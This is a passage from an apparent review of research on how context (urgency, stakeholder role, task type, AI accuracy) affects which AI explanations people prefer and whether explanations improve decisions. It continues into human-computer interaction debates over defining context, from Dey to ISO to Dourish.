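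For routine reminders, Mathur and colleagues found no difference between the two sources. For emergency alerts, participants rated the sensor-based explanations higher on every measure except empathy. Willingness to adopt the assistant was 0.55 points higher on a seven-point scale. On five-point scales, the differences were 0.39 for satisfaction, 0.36 for reliance, 0.29 for likeability, 0.26 for intelligence and 0.25 for trust. These differences were modest, but the interaction between urgency and source was statistically clear on all six measures.

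Ignoring urgency would have hidden this difference. Averaged over both situations, the sensors had an advantage of 0.18 points in satisfaction. A designer who saw only that average might use sensor data for everything, even though it would not improve satisfaction with reminders and some participants were uneasy about so much monitoring.

Each participant heard Robin speak in one of four ways: warm, blunt, outgoing or reserved. Participants rated the warm version higher than the blunt one on six measures, with no difference for intelligence. Mathur and colleagues found no sign that the effect of manner depended on urgency, though with only 35 people in each group, they could have missed a small effect. The effect of the information source, however, did depend on manner. Switching from past conversations to sensor data raised trust by 0.31 points when Robin was reserved but barely changed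 it (−0.03) when Robin was outgoing.

The stakeholders and the system were the same in both situations, and Robin's explanations had broadly the same purpose, to justify an interruption. The situations differed in urgency, but also in how dangerous they were and how often they would recur, so urgency may not explain the whole result. A simpler interpretation is that participants just preferred the stronger evidence. What someone said last week is a good reason to remind him about the rubbish but rather weak evidence that his house is on fire now. That preference would still be an effect of context, since the strength of evidence depends on what it has to support.

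The participants used their own computers to judge explanations given to a fictional man, and 84% already had more than a little experience with voice assistants. None of them was in danger or in a hurry. Someone woken by an alarm at night may not want to hear about the sensors until the danger is over.

### Different people in the same clinic

Studies can also keep the setting roughly constant and compare stakeholders. In 2024, researchers in the Netherlands interviewed eight clinicians and eight AI experts for *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*. In November 2026, Mingels, Piehl and colleagues reanalysed the same interviews in *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*. They had come to doubt the first study's assumption that more and better information would be enough for clinicians to use AI appropriately.

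The clinicians mainly wanted to know how to use the system's output: which patients it applied to, what its limitations were and how much weight to give it against their own judgment. The experts paid more attention to performance measures and technical settings. *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems*, a review of research on health professionals' perspectives, includes two studies with similar findings. Their participants wanted to understand the output and had no interest in the model itself.

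But the two kinds of information overlap more than this suggests. One expert said doctors know that higher is better for AUC, a common measure of how well a model separates patients with a condition from those without it. The expert thought most doctors wrongly assume the figure holds for every patient, when a model may predict well for one subgroup and badly for another. A clinician who asks whether a prediction applies to her patient is asking a practical question, and the model's performance by subgroup is a large part of the answer, but she may not know to ask for it.

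Some clinicians learned by experimenting. One described entering an age of 70 for an unusually fit 80-year-old to see how a more vigorous patient might respond to treatment. In effect, this clinician was producing a counterfactual to answer their own question. This could easily mislead, though, because the model would return its prediction for a 70-year-old, who is not the same as a fit 80-year-old.

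All 16 people worked in Dutch specialist or academic centres, so their environments were similar and they differed mainly in role. However, they weren't discussing one particular system. The interviewer also asked the clinicians what information they would like, but asked the experts what they thought clinicians should receive. The interviews therefore compare the clinicians' needs with the experts' opinions about those needs, and they can't show what the experts would want for themselves. Of the 26 clinicians invited, 18 declined to take part, eight of them for lack of time. Those eight may well be the people with the least patience for long explanations.

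Physicians and patients may also need different explanations. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a news report, describes a study that used clinical scenarios to compare physicians with people standing in for patients. Both groups valued explanations in terms of causes and mechanisms, but the patient group was significantly more satisfied with counterfactuals. This fits the loan case, where the counterfactual was most useful to the person affected by the decision. Physicians differ from patients both in medical knowledge and in what they have to do with a diagnosis, and either could explain the result.

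The same clinician's need for explanation can change within a day. In interviews for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, six participants linked the need for an explanation to how complex the patient's condition or the decision was. A nurse saw less need for an explanation when a system allocates beds than when it diagnoses a pneumonia that could be mistaken for another lung disease. Two participants thought junior staff needed explanations more than senior staff did.

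A clinician in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, a study of HIV care, would look at an explanation only if the system's estimate of a patient's risk differed from the clinician's own. The need for an explanation therefore changes from one patient to the next, even though the person, system, task and clinic stay the same. Dominik and Drechsler's formula describes this well, since someone who can already derive the result from what she believes needs no explanation. The drawback is that if the clinician and the system make the same mistake, the clinician won't look at the explanation because the two estimates agree.

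### Whether a preferred explanation is a better one

People's stated preferences are the best evidence available on some questions. If the jurors would rather have an accurate kidney match than an explained one, a comprehension test couldn't prove them wrong, because they were asked what they were willing to give up. Preferences can also show what people are trying to do. The popularity of counterfactuals in the loan scenario suggests that many participants were thinking about how to get the loan. That would be useful to a designer who had assumed they only wanted to understand the decision.

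Preferences are much weaker evidence that an explanation is accurate or that anyone has understood it. Ahn and Alikhani wrote their explanations for imaginary decisions and told participants that the AI system was reliable, and Mathur and colleagues used a language model to generate theirs from invented scenarios. Neither study explained real decisions, so participants could not have preferred the more faithful explanation. Ahn and Alikhani also concede that they measured how well people felt they understood, which may differ from how well they actually understood.

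People's prior beliefs also affect which explanations they prefer. In Ahn and Alikhani's study, 135 people judged an explanation partly by whether it mentioned a factor they considered important or irrelevant. One person in the loan scenario wrote, "Income matters." Someone with this belief would probably prefer the bank's comparison with the average applicant, where income comes first, to the equally faithful comparison with the neighbour.

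Trust has a similar weakness as a measure of quality. Ríos-Díaz (2026), in *Social signals dominate clinician trust in medical AI*, asked 275 Spanish health professionals to rate 16 imaginary clinical AI systems. Explainability affected their trust about six times as much as stated accuracy did (standardised effects of 0.63 and 0.10). The agreement of colleagues had about the same effect as explainability, and familiarity with the interface had a slightly larger one. If explainability can raise trust this much while stated accuracy has little effect, higher trust is not a sign that an explanation is good. Demographic information explained only 6% of the differences in participants' initial trust, which suggests that a clinician's needs would be hard to infer from a staff profile.

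People may also want an explanation without being able to use it to catch an error. Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 physicians in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*. Of these, 88% agreed that it was important for AI to explain a diagnosis, yet half of the participants trusted false diagnoses. Explanations tend to change how much weight clinicians give to AI advice without necessarily helping them tell good advice from bad (*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, 2026).

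An explanation can satisfy someone and leave them worse off. If the loan officer's true answer about income persuades the applicant to change jobs, the applicant might give that answer the top rating in a survey the same afternoon, then learn when she reapplies a year later that changing jobs lowered her score.

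## When do explanations help people make better decisions?

Suppose an explanation raises novices' accuracy at a task from 60% to 70% but lowers experts' accuracy from 80% to 70%. In a study with equal numbers of novices and experts, average accuracy would be 70% with or without the explanation. The average effect would be zero even though the explanation helped novices and hurt experts. This is an interaction effect between the explanation and expertise. The average effect also depends on whom the researchers recruit. With three novices for every expert, the same explanation would raise average accuracy by 5 percentage points, and with three experts for every novice, it would lower it by 5.

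Averaging over decisions can hide just as much. An explanation may make people follow a system's advice more often, which helps when the advice is right and hurts when it is wrong. Suppose the advice is right in a share p of cases. A person follows a share a of the right advice, and gets the answer right despite a share r of the wrong advice. Then:

accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × r

A low r means overreliance, and a low value of a means the person rejects good advice. If an explanation raises a by 10 points and lowers r by 10, accuracy rises by 6 points with a system that is right 80% of the time, but falls by 2 points with one that is right 40% of the time. Preference studies can't measure these effects, because doing so requires decisions with known right answers.

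### What the averages show

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People working with an AI system did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Whether the system gave an explanation made no significant difference to either comparison.

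Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that researchers might put less emphasis on explanations. But their average would look the same whether explanations did nothing anywhere or helped in some settings and harmed in others. They suspected that the effect of explanations depends on other factors, such as the type of AI, but had too few studies to detect this.

Vaccaro and colleagues found that how well people and AI perform together depends a great deal on which of them is better at the task alone. In one set of experiments that all used the same design, people classified birds correctly 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are better than the system at a task are also better at judging when to trust it.

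The same researchers now run a version of the analysis that covers only generative AI and that AI agents update automatically. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports that it included 1,955 results from 420 papers by late October 2026. Explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone (p = .002), an apparent reversal of the earlier result. This is weak evidence that explanations caused the gains, because experiments with explanations may differ from the others in many ways. The paper also doesn't report a similar link when the comparison is with the better of human and AI.

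People who follow an AI that is more accurate than they are will make better decisions than people working alone, even if they don't understand its explanations. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) describes an earlier experiment in which explanations seemed to improve decisions because they tended to make people more willing to accept the AI's predictions, right or wrong. Accuracy rose because the AI was far more accurate than the people.

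A fairer test compares advice with an explanation to the same advice without one. A review of medical imaging research, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a map of the image regions that influenced it. The explanation added 0.8 points, which was not statistically significant. Without the prediction-only result, readers might credit the explanation with the full 6-point gain.

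### Different tasks, different results

Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, tested the same kinds of explanation on two tasks. In one, 782 participants predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. In the other, 561 predicted whether spruce or fir was the main tree in an area. Each participant made 32 predictions and could change each one after seeing the model's prediction. Some saw no explanation, and others saw one of four kinds: the importance of each input, feature attributions, similar past cases, or counterfactuals.

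Wang and Yin checked whether each kind of explanation helped people understand the model, recognize its uncertainty, and trust it only when it was right. In the tree task, many of the explanations did none of these things. In the reoffending task, attributions did more of them than the other kinds. Counterfactuals, which were popular in Ahn and Alikhani's loan scenario, did not seem to help people trust the model at the right times.

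The two tasks were meant to differ in how much people knew about them, and in a pilot 83% of participants said they knew more about reoffending than about forests. But people who feel they know more about reoffending may not predict it any better, and the tasks differ in other ways too. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) reports that Wang and Yin extended the work in 2022 and found the same advantage for attributions among people with some knowledge of the task, with both simple and complex models.

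Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found a sharper contrast. In their visual task, participants chose the missing panel in a grid of shapes from eight options. Their verbal task used logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The participants were all university students with science and engineering backgrounds, and they earned money for each correct answer.

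In the first of three studies, 27 students answered each visual puzzle alone, then saw the AI's prediction, and then saw an explanation. The prediction improved their accuracy, but the explanation increased only their confidence. When the prediction was wrong, their accuracy was 34% both before and after the explanation. When the prediction was right, their accuracy fell from 65% to 62% after the explanation, a difference too small to mean much.

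The second study gave 100 students ten hard visual puzzles, chosen so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four. It compared four kinds of support:

- the predicted answer alone
- the prediction with a written explanation by a language model
- the prediction with a heatmap of the image regions that influenced it
- the prediction with the probability that the model gave to each answer

None of the three additions significantly improved accuracy over the prediction alone. Students recovered from 16.2% of the AI's errors when they had written explanations and 37.5% when they had probabilities. A gap this wide would matter in practice, but it narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = .055), and each student had only four errors to recover from. The August 2026 revision of the paper therefore calls the advantage of probabilities descriptive and doesn't claim they work better.

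With the LSAT questions, the order reversed. Eighty students answered ten questions, again with six right predictions and four wrong ones. The language model's explanations led to the highest accuracy and the most recovery from errors, ahead of both probabilities and explanations written by human experts. (The paper prints the same test statistic for accuracy and for error recovery, H = 22.30, so one of the two may be a copying error.)

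Cohen and colleagues suggest that a written explanation suits a verbal problem because readers can compare it directly with the argument in the question, whereas with a visual puzzle they have to translate the text back into shapes. For the puzzles, the model often spread its probabilities over several answers, which showed students that it was unsure. But it often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer on the LSAT questions, so the probability didn't alert students to the error.

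Either account could be right. The task, the model, the explanations and the pattern of probabilities all changed between the studies, and Cohen and colleagues accept that they can't separate the effects of these changes. A cleaner experiment would vary the task and the form of support together while holding the quality of the explanations constant, although it is hard to say what equal quality would mean for a paragraph about logic and one about shapes.

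### Do experts and novices react differently?

There is little real evidence for the pattern in the invented example at the start, plausible as it is. *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) comes fairly close to testing it. In the study, 47 trained tutors and 48 people from a crowdsourcing site judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, for example by crediting effort rather than just saying "good job". The language model GPT-4 labelled each case, and the researchers arranged for 80% of its labels to be right. Participants saw no label, a label alone, or a label with written reasoning, highlighted phrases or both.

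| | Tutors: accuracy (%) | Tutors: errors when the AI was wrong (%) | Non-tutors: accuracy (%) | Non-tutors: errors when the AI was wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 69.6 | 51.6 | 71.4 | 53.6 |
| Label only | 70.3 | 66.0 | 74.2 | 75.5 |
| With reasoning | 72.6 | 75.0 | 74.8 | 79.7 |
| With highlighting | 70.7 | 65.4 | 76.2 | 79.2 |
| With both | 72.9 | 71.8 | 76.8 | 83.9 |

Written reasoning significantly increased overreliance, but neither form of explanation significantly affected accuracy. When the tutors saw reasoning as well as a label, they corrected fewer of the AI's errors (25%, down from 34%) but followed more of its right labels (85%, up from about 79%). Right labels were four times as common as wrong ones, so the formula gives a slight increase in overall accuracy. No group reached the 80% that the AI would have scored alone.

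Chen and colleagues conclude that experienced tutors too often override good advice, but their data support this only weakly. The tutors benefited less from the AI on average, but the interaction between AI assistance and group was not significant (p = .341). Without the AI, the tutors did no better than the other participants, so they were probably not experts at this task. They were also younger, with an average age of 22 compared with 39, which could also have affected the results.

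Job titles and years of service seem to be poor measures of skill in medicine too. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* found that dermatologists with less than five years' experience gained no more from AI advice than established ones. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, qualified radiographers were not significantly more accurate than students, perhaps because some had only just qualified. A review of medical studies, *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, found that the most consistent influences were whether the AI was correct and what clinicians already thought of AI. Expertise and explainability had less consistent effects.

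### Whether people can check the advice

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the advice. In its clearest example, an AI states that a maze has a way out and highlights a route. Tracing the route to see whether it crosses a wall is much quicker than solving the maze, so people can accept good answers and spend their effort on the bad ones. But if the route crosses a wall, there may still be another way out, and the person has to look for it.

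For decisions like this, Fok and Weld consider faithfulness largely irrelevant. The highlighted route is useful however the AI found it. By contrast, an attribution for a reoffending prediction can match the model's computation exactly, but a judge still can't tell from it whether the defendant will reoffend. The loan officer is somewhere in between, because she can check whether the bank correctly recorded the applicant's 3 years in the job, but not whether the applicant would repay.

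Fok and Weld compared 29 published results on whether people with an AI and its explanations outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. They classified the explanations in five of the results as letting people verify the AI's recommendation, and in all five, people with the AI and its explanations outperformed both. The same was true in only three of the other 24 results, and in those three, people did equally well when they saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence.

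The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations were verifiable, after the studies' results had appeared. They count written arguments for answers to logic problems as unverifiable, yet such arguments helped students catch errors in Cohen and colleagues' LSAT study. The newer explanations may have been easier to check, and Fok and Weld say that verifiability is a matter of degree and depends on the person, the task and the explanation. But without an independent measure of verifiability, researchers may call an explanation verifiable because it worked. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) proposes measuring whether a justification helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. This would be useful for comparing systems, but it measures nearly the same success that verifiability is supposed to explain.

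*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two older experiments and suggests a different condition. Explanations help when they supply information that people's own judgments don't already reflect. All three kinds of explanation improved accuracy in a task about spotting deceptive text. In a task about judging whether a text was positive or negative, the explanations added almost nothing to what people could see for themselves, so they could help little. Fok and Weld class explanations for deceptive reviews as unverifiable, so it seems that an explanation can help somewhat without letting people verify the AI's answer, even if it doesn't make them more accurate than the AI.

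An explanation that people can't check may still persuade them. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people followed an AI's predictions more often when a language model explained them. Much of the increase came from cases where the prediction was wrong, and overall accuracy barely changed. But in a fact-checking experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, explanations didn't affect people's confidence or how much they said they relied on the AI.

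### What checking costs

People may not check an explanation even when they can. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* treats this as a choice in which people weigh the effort of working on the task against the convenience of relying on the AI. In five experiments, a total of 731 participants solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. Overreliance depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to follow, and how much money was at stake. On this account, many explanations have no effect because they don't make checking easy enough. However, mazes suit the theory unusually well because everyone knows how to check a route.

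In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave 162 people answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about wildlife conservation, such as where a study took place or what it found. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and the third saw a language model's explanation of why the answer was or wasn't correct.

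| | Full article | Three paragraphs | Language-model explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgment (seconds) | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Accuracy (%) | 85.7 | 83.1 | 80.8 |
| Answers accepted (%) | 71.5 | 64.7 | 86.5 |
| Right answers accepted (%, calculated) | 91 | 84 | 98 |
| Wrong answers accepted (%, calculated) | 26 | 19 | 59 |

The last two rows follow from the accuracy, the acceptance rate and the 30% share of answers that were wrong. Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups, but people with the explanation accepted more than twice as many wrong answers as those with the article. They made up for most of this by accepting almost every right answer. They were also the fastest, but they had no article to check the explanation against, so their speed doesn't mean that checking took less effort.

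Irons and colleagues also found that the difference between the groups depended on the type of answer. The groups were about equally accurate on simple answers, such as a location, but people with the full article did significantly better than those with the explanation when the answer drew on several parts of the article. This result fits the idea that people stop checking when it becomes laborious, but the analysis was exploratory. A short explanation may also leave out what the reader needs, in which case more effort wouldn't help. The participants were members of the public with little at stake, and professional data curators might be more careful.

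Explanations also take time to read. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, written reasoning raised the tutors' average time per case from 5.9 to 10.3 seconds without a significant gain in accuracy. People in a hurry may simply accept the advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in pathology, found that an index of how far its 28 participants moved towards the AI's advice rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under time pressure (p = .017). The increase was modest, and the comparison tested the effect of advice rather than explanations, so it doesn't show whether an explanation would have helped or hurt.

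*Raising the Stakes* (2025) found that people took longer when more was at stake but tended to follow wrong advice more often, although this increase was only a trend. If people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, higher stakes should make them check more carefully. They may instead spend the extra time finding reasons to agree with the AI, or a mistake of their own may feel worse than one they share with it.

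An approach that takes less effort is to tell people when an answer is worth checking. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people could verify a language model's answers by following links or searching the web. Those who saw how uncertain the model was about an answer as a whole checked right answers less than wrong ones. This only works if the model is less certain when it is wrong, and it often wasn't on Cohen and colleagues' LSAT questions.

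### How often the system is wrong

If people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as in Irons and colleagues' study, whether the full article or the explanation helped them more would depend on the system's accuracy. With a system that is right half the time, people with the article would judge about 82% of answers correctly, compared with 69% for people with the explanation. With a system that is right 95% of the time, people with the explanation would do better, judging 95% correctly compared with 90%. The two groups would do equally well with a system that is right about 82% of the time.

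So the same explanation, with the same effect on people's behaviour, can be harmful with one system and useful with another. The calculation leaves out how much harm each kind of mistake does. If accepting a wrong answer does far more damage than rejecting a right one, the article could still be the better choice at 95%.

People would probably change their behaviour, too. They might check less after a long run of right answers, or lose patience with a system that is often wrong. They also respond to how confident the system seems. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* describes a stock-trading experiment in which a highly confident AI gave wrong advice. People followed that advice more often when the explanation used similar examples than when it used features or rules. The effect of the explanation's form depended on the AI's confidence.

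Experimenters usually set the AI's error rate themselves. The AI was wrong 20% of the time in Chen and colleagues' experiment, 30% in Irons and colleagues' and 40% in the two larger studies by Cohen and colleagues. Cohen and colleagues picked hard questions to give students enough errors to catch. None of these studies varied the error rate, so they can't show how it affects people's behaviour. Chen and colleagues also made sure that the first five pieces of advice were right, so that early mistakes wouldn't put people off.

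## How has human-computer interaction research defined context?

Experimenters who study explanations have treated urgency, expertise, the type of task and the accuracy of the AI as parts of the context, but they have no shared rule for what else to include. Researchers in human-computer interaction, the field that studies how people use computers, began looking for such a rule in the early 1990s. They needed one because a portable computer, unlike a desktop, might be used in a meeting, a library or a car, and designers wanted it to behave differently in each.

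### Lists for a palm-sized computer

*Context-Aware Computing Applications* (Schilit, Adams and Want, 1994) described programs for the PARCTAB, a palm-sized wireless computer. The system used infrared signals to identify which room the user was in. A program could then list the nearest printers first, open the drawing that belonged to a particular meeting room, or show a reminder the next time the user met a particular colleague. Another program used a badge attached to the coffee maker to play a rooster sound whenever anyone made coffee.

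In "Context-Aware Computing Applications" (1994), Schilit, Adams and Want named three important aspects of context: where the user is, who is with them and what resources are nearby. They also included lighting, noise, the cost and capacity of the network, and the social situation, such as whether the user is with a manager or a co-worker. They expected a limited amount of information about the immediate surroundings to matter most, because that is the part of the world people can see, hear and touch.

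The list included more aspects of context than the programs used. The sample conditions for triggering an action covered only the date and time, the location, and which people or devices were present. A program could detect that the user was in a room with her manager, but not that the manager was annoyed with her.

*Towards a Better Understanding of Context and Context-Awareness* (Dey and Abowd, 2000) reviewed the lists that other researchers had drawn up. Schilit and Theimer, who introduced the term "context-aware" in 1994, listed location, nearby people and objects, and changes to those objects. Brown and colleagues included the time of day, the season and the temperature. Ryan and colleagues chose location, environment, identity and time. Dey had earlier listed the user's emotional state and focus of attention.

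Dey and Abowd objected that such a list doesn't help designers decide whether something not on it counts as context. For example, a designer at a bank might wonder whether to consider an applicant's mood when wording a refusal. Mood isn't on Ryan and colleagues' list, but that could mean either that it isn't context or that nobody thought of it. Other researchers had avoided this problem by defining context as the user's "environment" or "situation", but that only replaces one vague word with another.

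Dey and Abowd found three definitions closer to what they wanted, including the one by Schilit and colleagues, but still too specific. The physical surroundings may be vital in one situation and irrelevant in another, so no list of important aspects can be right for every situation.

### Dey's definition

Their solution was to define context by what information can be used for. Dey repeated the definition a year later in a short article, *Understanding and Using Context*, which brought it to a wider audience. The article defines context as "any information that can be used to characterise the situation of an entity". Entities are the people, places and objects that matter when someone uses an application, including the user and the application.

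Dey tested this on a portable guide for an indoor tour. The weather isn't context because it doesn't affect an application used indoors, but the presence of other people is, because a visitor may be interested in the sites that her companions visit. Dey and Abowd used a spreadsheet that adds up weights as their test. Other people in the room aren't context for the spreadsheet, but the user's location is, since someone in the United States will want the total in pounds and someone in Canada in kilograms. The same fact can therefore be context for one application and not for another, which no list could express.

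Although Dey and Abowd had given up on defining context with a list, they considered four types of context more important in practice than any others. They called location, identity, time and activity the primary types. Their list differs from Ryan and colleagues' in replacing "environment", which they dismissed as a synonym for context, with "activity". The primary types can also be used to find other information. For example, a person's identity can be used to look up her phone number, and a place and a date together can be used to look up a weather forecast.

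The definition is meant to settle whether something is context, while the list only suggests where a designer should look first, so the two are less inconsistent than they look. But somebody still has to decide what is relevant, and Dey seems to have become less confident that designers could do this. In 2000, he and Abowd gave the decision to the designer, who has spent longer than users analysing the possible situations. They thought most users wouldn't know which information might matter. By 2001, Dey conceded that designers "will obviously not think of everything" that individual users need, and hoped that users could adapt applications for themselves.

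### Does the definition exclude anything?

The words "can be used" make Dey's definition very wide, because almost any fact could characterise somebody's situation in some circumstances. Dey gives the weather as an example of something that isn't context, but it would characterise the situation of a visitor who came indoors to escape the rain and wants a tour that lasts until it stops. In the spreadsheet example, the presence of other people would matter if the weights belonged to hospital patients and a stranger could see the screen.

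Dey could reply that the weather is irrelevant to his tour guide because the guide doesn't use it. This works, but it means that the designer's choice of features, rather than the definition, rules out the weather. The definition therefore doesn't help a designer decide which features to build.

The loan case has the same problem. The applicant's rent, the loan officer's workload, the neighbour's approval and the number of days until the end of the month could all be used to characterise her situation, so all four satisfy the definition, even though some probably don't affect which explanation she needs.

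Osmani and van der Meer, in *Context*, criticise Dey for leaving "situation" undefined and for not making clear who decides what counts as context. They note that location may matter to a system that offers personalised services but not to a person walking in the park. They therefore define context information as whatever an entity considers relevant to its own activity. An activity is something the entity does to achieve a goal.

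They also give a mathematical version, which they describe as preliminary. A fact f is context information for an activity a if:

decision(f, a) = 1 and relevance(f, a) ≥ priority(a)

The entity sets all three values. The decision is 1 if the entity considers the fact to be context and 0 if it doesn't, and the priority is the importance of the activity on a scale from 0 to 1. But relevance, as defined, can't be lower than the activity's priority, so the second condition always holds. Whether a fact counts as context therefore depends only on the entity's decision, and the formula doesn't specify how the entity makes it.

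Letting the entity decide what is relevant does exclude some information from context, but for explanations it excludes too much. A loan applicant may have no idea whether the bank uses a simple formula or a random forest, and so can't consider it relevant. Yet Günther and colleagues showed that a counterfactual that is safe to follow with one may be poor advice with the other.

### The international standard

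The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has defined context for a narrower purpose, to judge whether people can use a product. ISO (1998) defined the context of use as the users, tasks, equipment, and physical and social environments. The current version, ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018), defines it as a "combination of users, goals and tasks, resources, and environment". The environment now includes technical, cultural and organisational conditions as well as physical and social ones. ISO confirmed this version without changes in 2023.

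The ISO standard treats usability as an outcome of use, not a property of the product. A product is usable only to the extent that particular users can achieve particular goals with it in a particular context. Martens and colleagues take a similar view of explanations, and ISO's components resemble the four elements that Langer and colleagues use.

| Element in Langer and colleagues | Nearest component in ISO's definition | Main difference |
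|---|---|---|
| Stakeholder | Users | ISO's users operate or support the system or use its output, while stakeholders also include people it affects indirectly |
| Task | Goals and tasks | ISO separates the intended outcome from the activities that lead to it |
| System | None | The system is the "object of interest", which sits inside the context but isn't a component of it |
| Environment | Environment, resources | ISO counts available time as a resource |

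The most important difference concerns the system. If the product is the bank's whole loan service, including its explanations, then replacing the linear formula with a random forest changes the product but not the context of use. If the product is only the explanation, the model behind it could count as part of the technical environment. Langer and colleagues avoid this choice by making the system a separate element. This is more convenient for research on explanations, because researchers often need to find out whether the same kind of explanation works equally well with two different models.

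ISO is also revising a companion standard on how to describe the context of use, and registered the final text for formal approval in August 2026. The draft, ISO's *Systems and software engineering* (2026), states that there is always some uncertainty about which characteristics will affect usability, so how much to describe is a matter of judgement. It also notes that a group of users has an infinite number of possible characteristics, and that designers should keep only those that are relevant to a task and likely to lead to a requirement.

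Some of the draft's advice applies directly to explanations. According to the draft, expertise is seldom a useful characteristic, because all users start as novices and some become experts. ISO therefore advises designers to record the particular skills that a task needs, which fits the finding that job titles and years of service are poor measures of skill. ISO also asks designers to record conflicts between the organisation's objectives and the users' goals, though not to resolve them. For example, a bank may want few appeals, while an applicant it has refused wants to contest the decision. A description that listed only the applicant's goals would miss this conflict.

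A designer who follows the standard will probably overlook less than one who works without it. But designers can only follow the instruction to keep what is relevant if they can recognise what is relevant. The draft sensibly refers them to previous experience and knowledge of human factors, but both are still limited for explanations.

### What 150 definitions have in common

Another approach is to look for what existing definitions share, as Bazire and Brézillon did in *Understanding Context Before Using It* (2005). They compared the wording of about 150 definitions from the cognitive sciences and related disciplines, most of them found on the web. One of their two methods was latent semantic analysis, which estimates how similar texts are from patterns in the words they use.

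They concluded that six components account for the content of the definitions: constraint, influence, behaviour, nature, structure and system. Together, these suggest that context is a set of constraints that influence how a system (a person or a computer) behaves when it carries out a task.

The definitions analysed disagreed on whether context is inside or outside a person's mind, whether it is static or changes over time, whether it consists of information or processes, and whether it is a simple collection or an organised network. Analysing more definitions wouldn't settle these questions, because a survey of definitions can only show how people use the word. Whether context consists of information or processes had already become the subject of a sharper dispute.

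### Dourish's objection

In *What We Talk About When We Talk About Context* (2004), the computer scientist Paul Dourish argued that the search for a better definition had started from the wrong idea. He noticed that researchers who built context-aware systems often cited social scientists, such as the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, who had criticised computers for ignoring the settings in which people use them. The researchers responded by encoding more of the setting. Dourish thought this missed the criticism, which was that the setting isn't the kind of thing a program can encode.

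He identified four assumptions that the engineers' definitions shared and proposed an alternative to each. The assumptions make up the representational view of context, and the alternatives make up the interactional view.

| | Representational view | Interactional view |
|---|---|---|
| What context is | Information that a system can store | A relation: something is relevant, or not, to a particular activity |
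| Its limits | Designers can define them in advance for an application | They shift as the activity proceeds |
| Its stability | The relevant elements are the same each time the activity takes place | They are particular to each occasion |
| Its link to activity | The activity happens within the context, and the two are separate | The activity produces and maintains the context |

The representational view assumes that the relevance of a feature such as location is stable, even though its value changes as the user moves. On this view, a designer can decide once that location matters, and the system only has to look up the current value.

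Dourish illustrates the alternative with two friends talking about a book. The book's author is central, and who scored the winning goal in the 1953 FA Cup Final is irrelevant, unless the book is about sporting trivia. People would usually use the word "context" for matters in between, such as the friends' shared history or the author's coming visit to a local bookshop. But any of these matters can become the subject of the conversation at any moment, so nobody could sort them into context and content in advance. If one friend remarks that the place is too public for this conversation, for example, the location becomes part of what they are discussing.

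A telephone call about the refused loan could go the same way. The officer starts with the three attributions. The applicant mentions her ten years with another employer in the same trade, and the conversation turns to what the bank means by "years in job". Then a colleague walks into the applicant's office, and she asks for a letter instead because she doesn't want to discuss her debts aloud. Her office was irrelevant to the explanation until the colleague came in, but now it determines what form the explanation should take.

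Dourish bases his view on ethnomethodology, a branch of sociology that studies how people make their everyday actions understandable to one another. He borrows an example in which someone says, "I saw an accident on my way to the bank this morning". The speaker presents the accident as news and the trip as ordinary, and the listener accepts this by not asking why anyone would go to a bank. Dourish believes people settle what counts as context in much the same way, together and usually without noticing.

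What people can treat as relevant also depends on what they have learned to do. An apprentice shoemaker at first sees only the size, shape and colour of each piece of leather, but later sees how durable it is and what it would suit. Similarly, a contribution of −4 for years in the job may mean little to a first-time applicant, while an experienced loan officer may see someone who has recently changed employers and is likely to catch up. On this view, the officer's training is part of the context and also changes which other facts she can use.

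### How far the objection reaches

Dourish makes a moderate claim and a much stronger one. The moderate claim is that what is relevant can change during an activity, in ways nobody listed beforehand. His conversation example supports this well, and so does the case of the clinician in HIV care who wanted an explanation only when the system's estimate of a patient's risk differed from the clinician's own.

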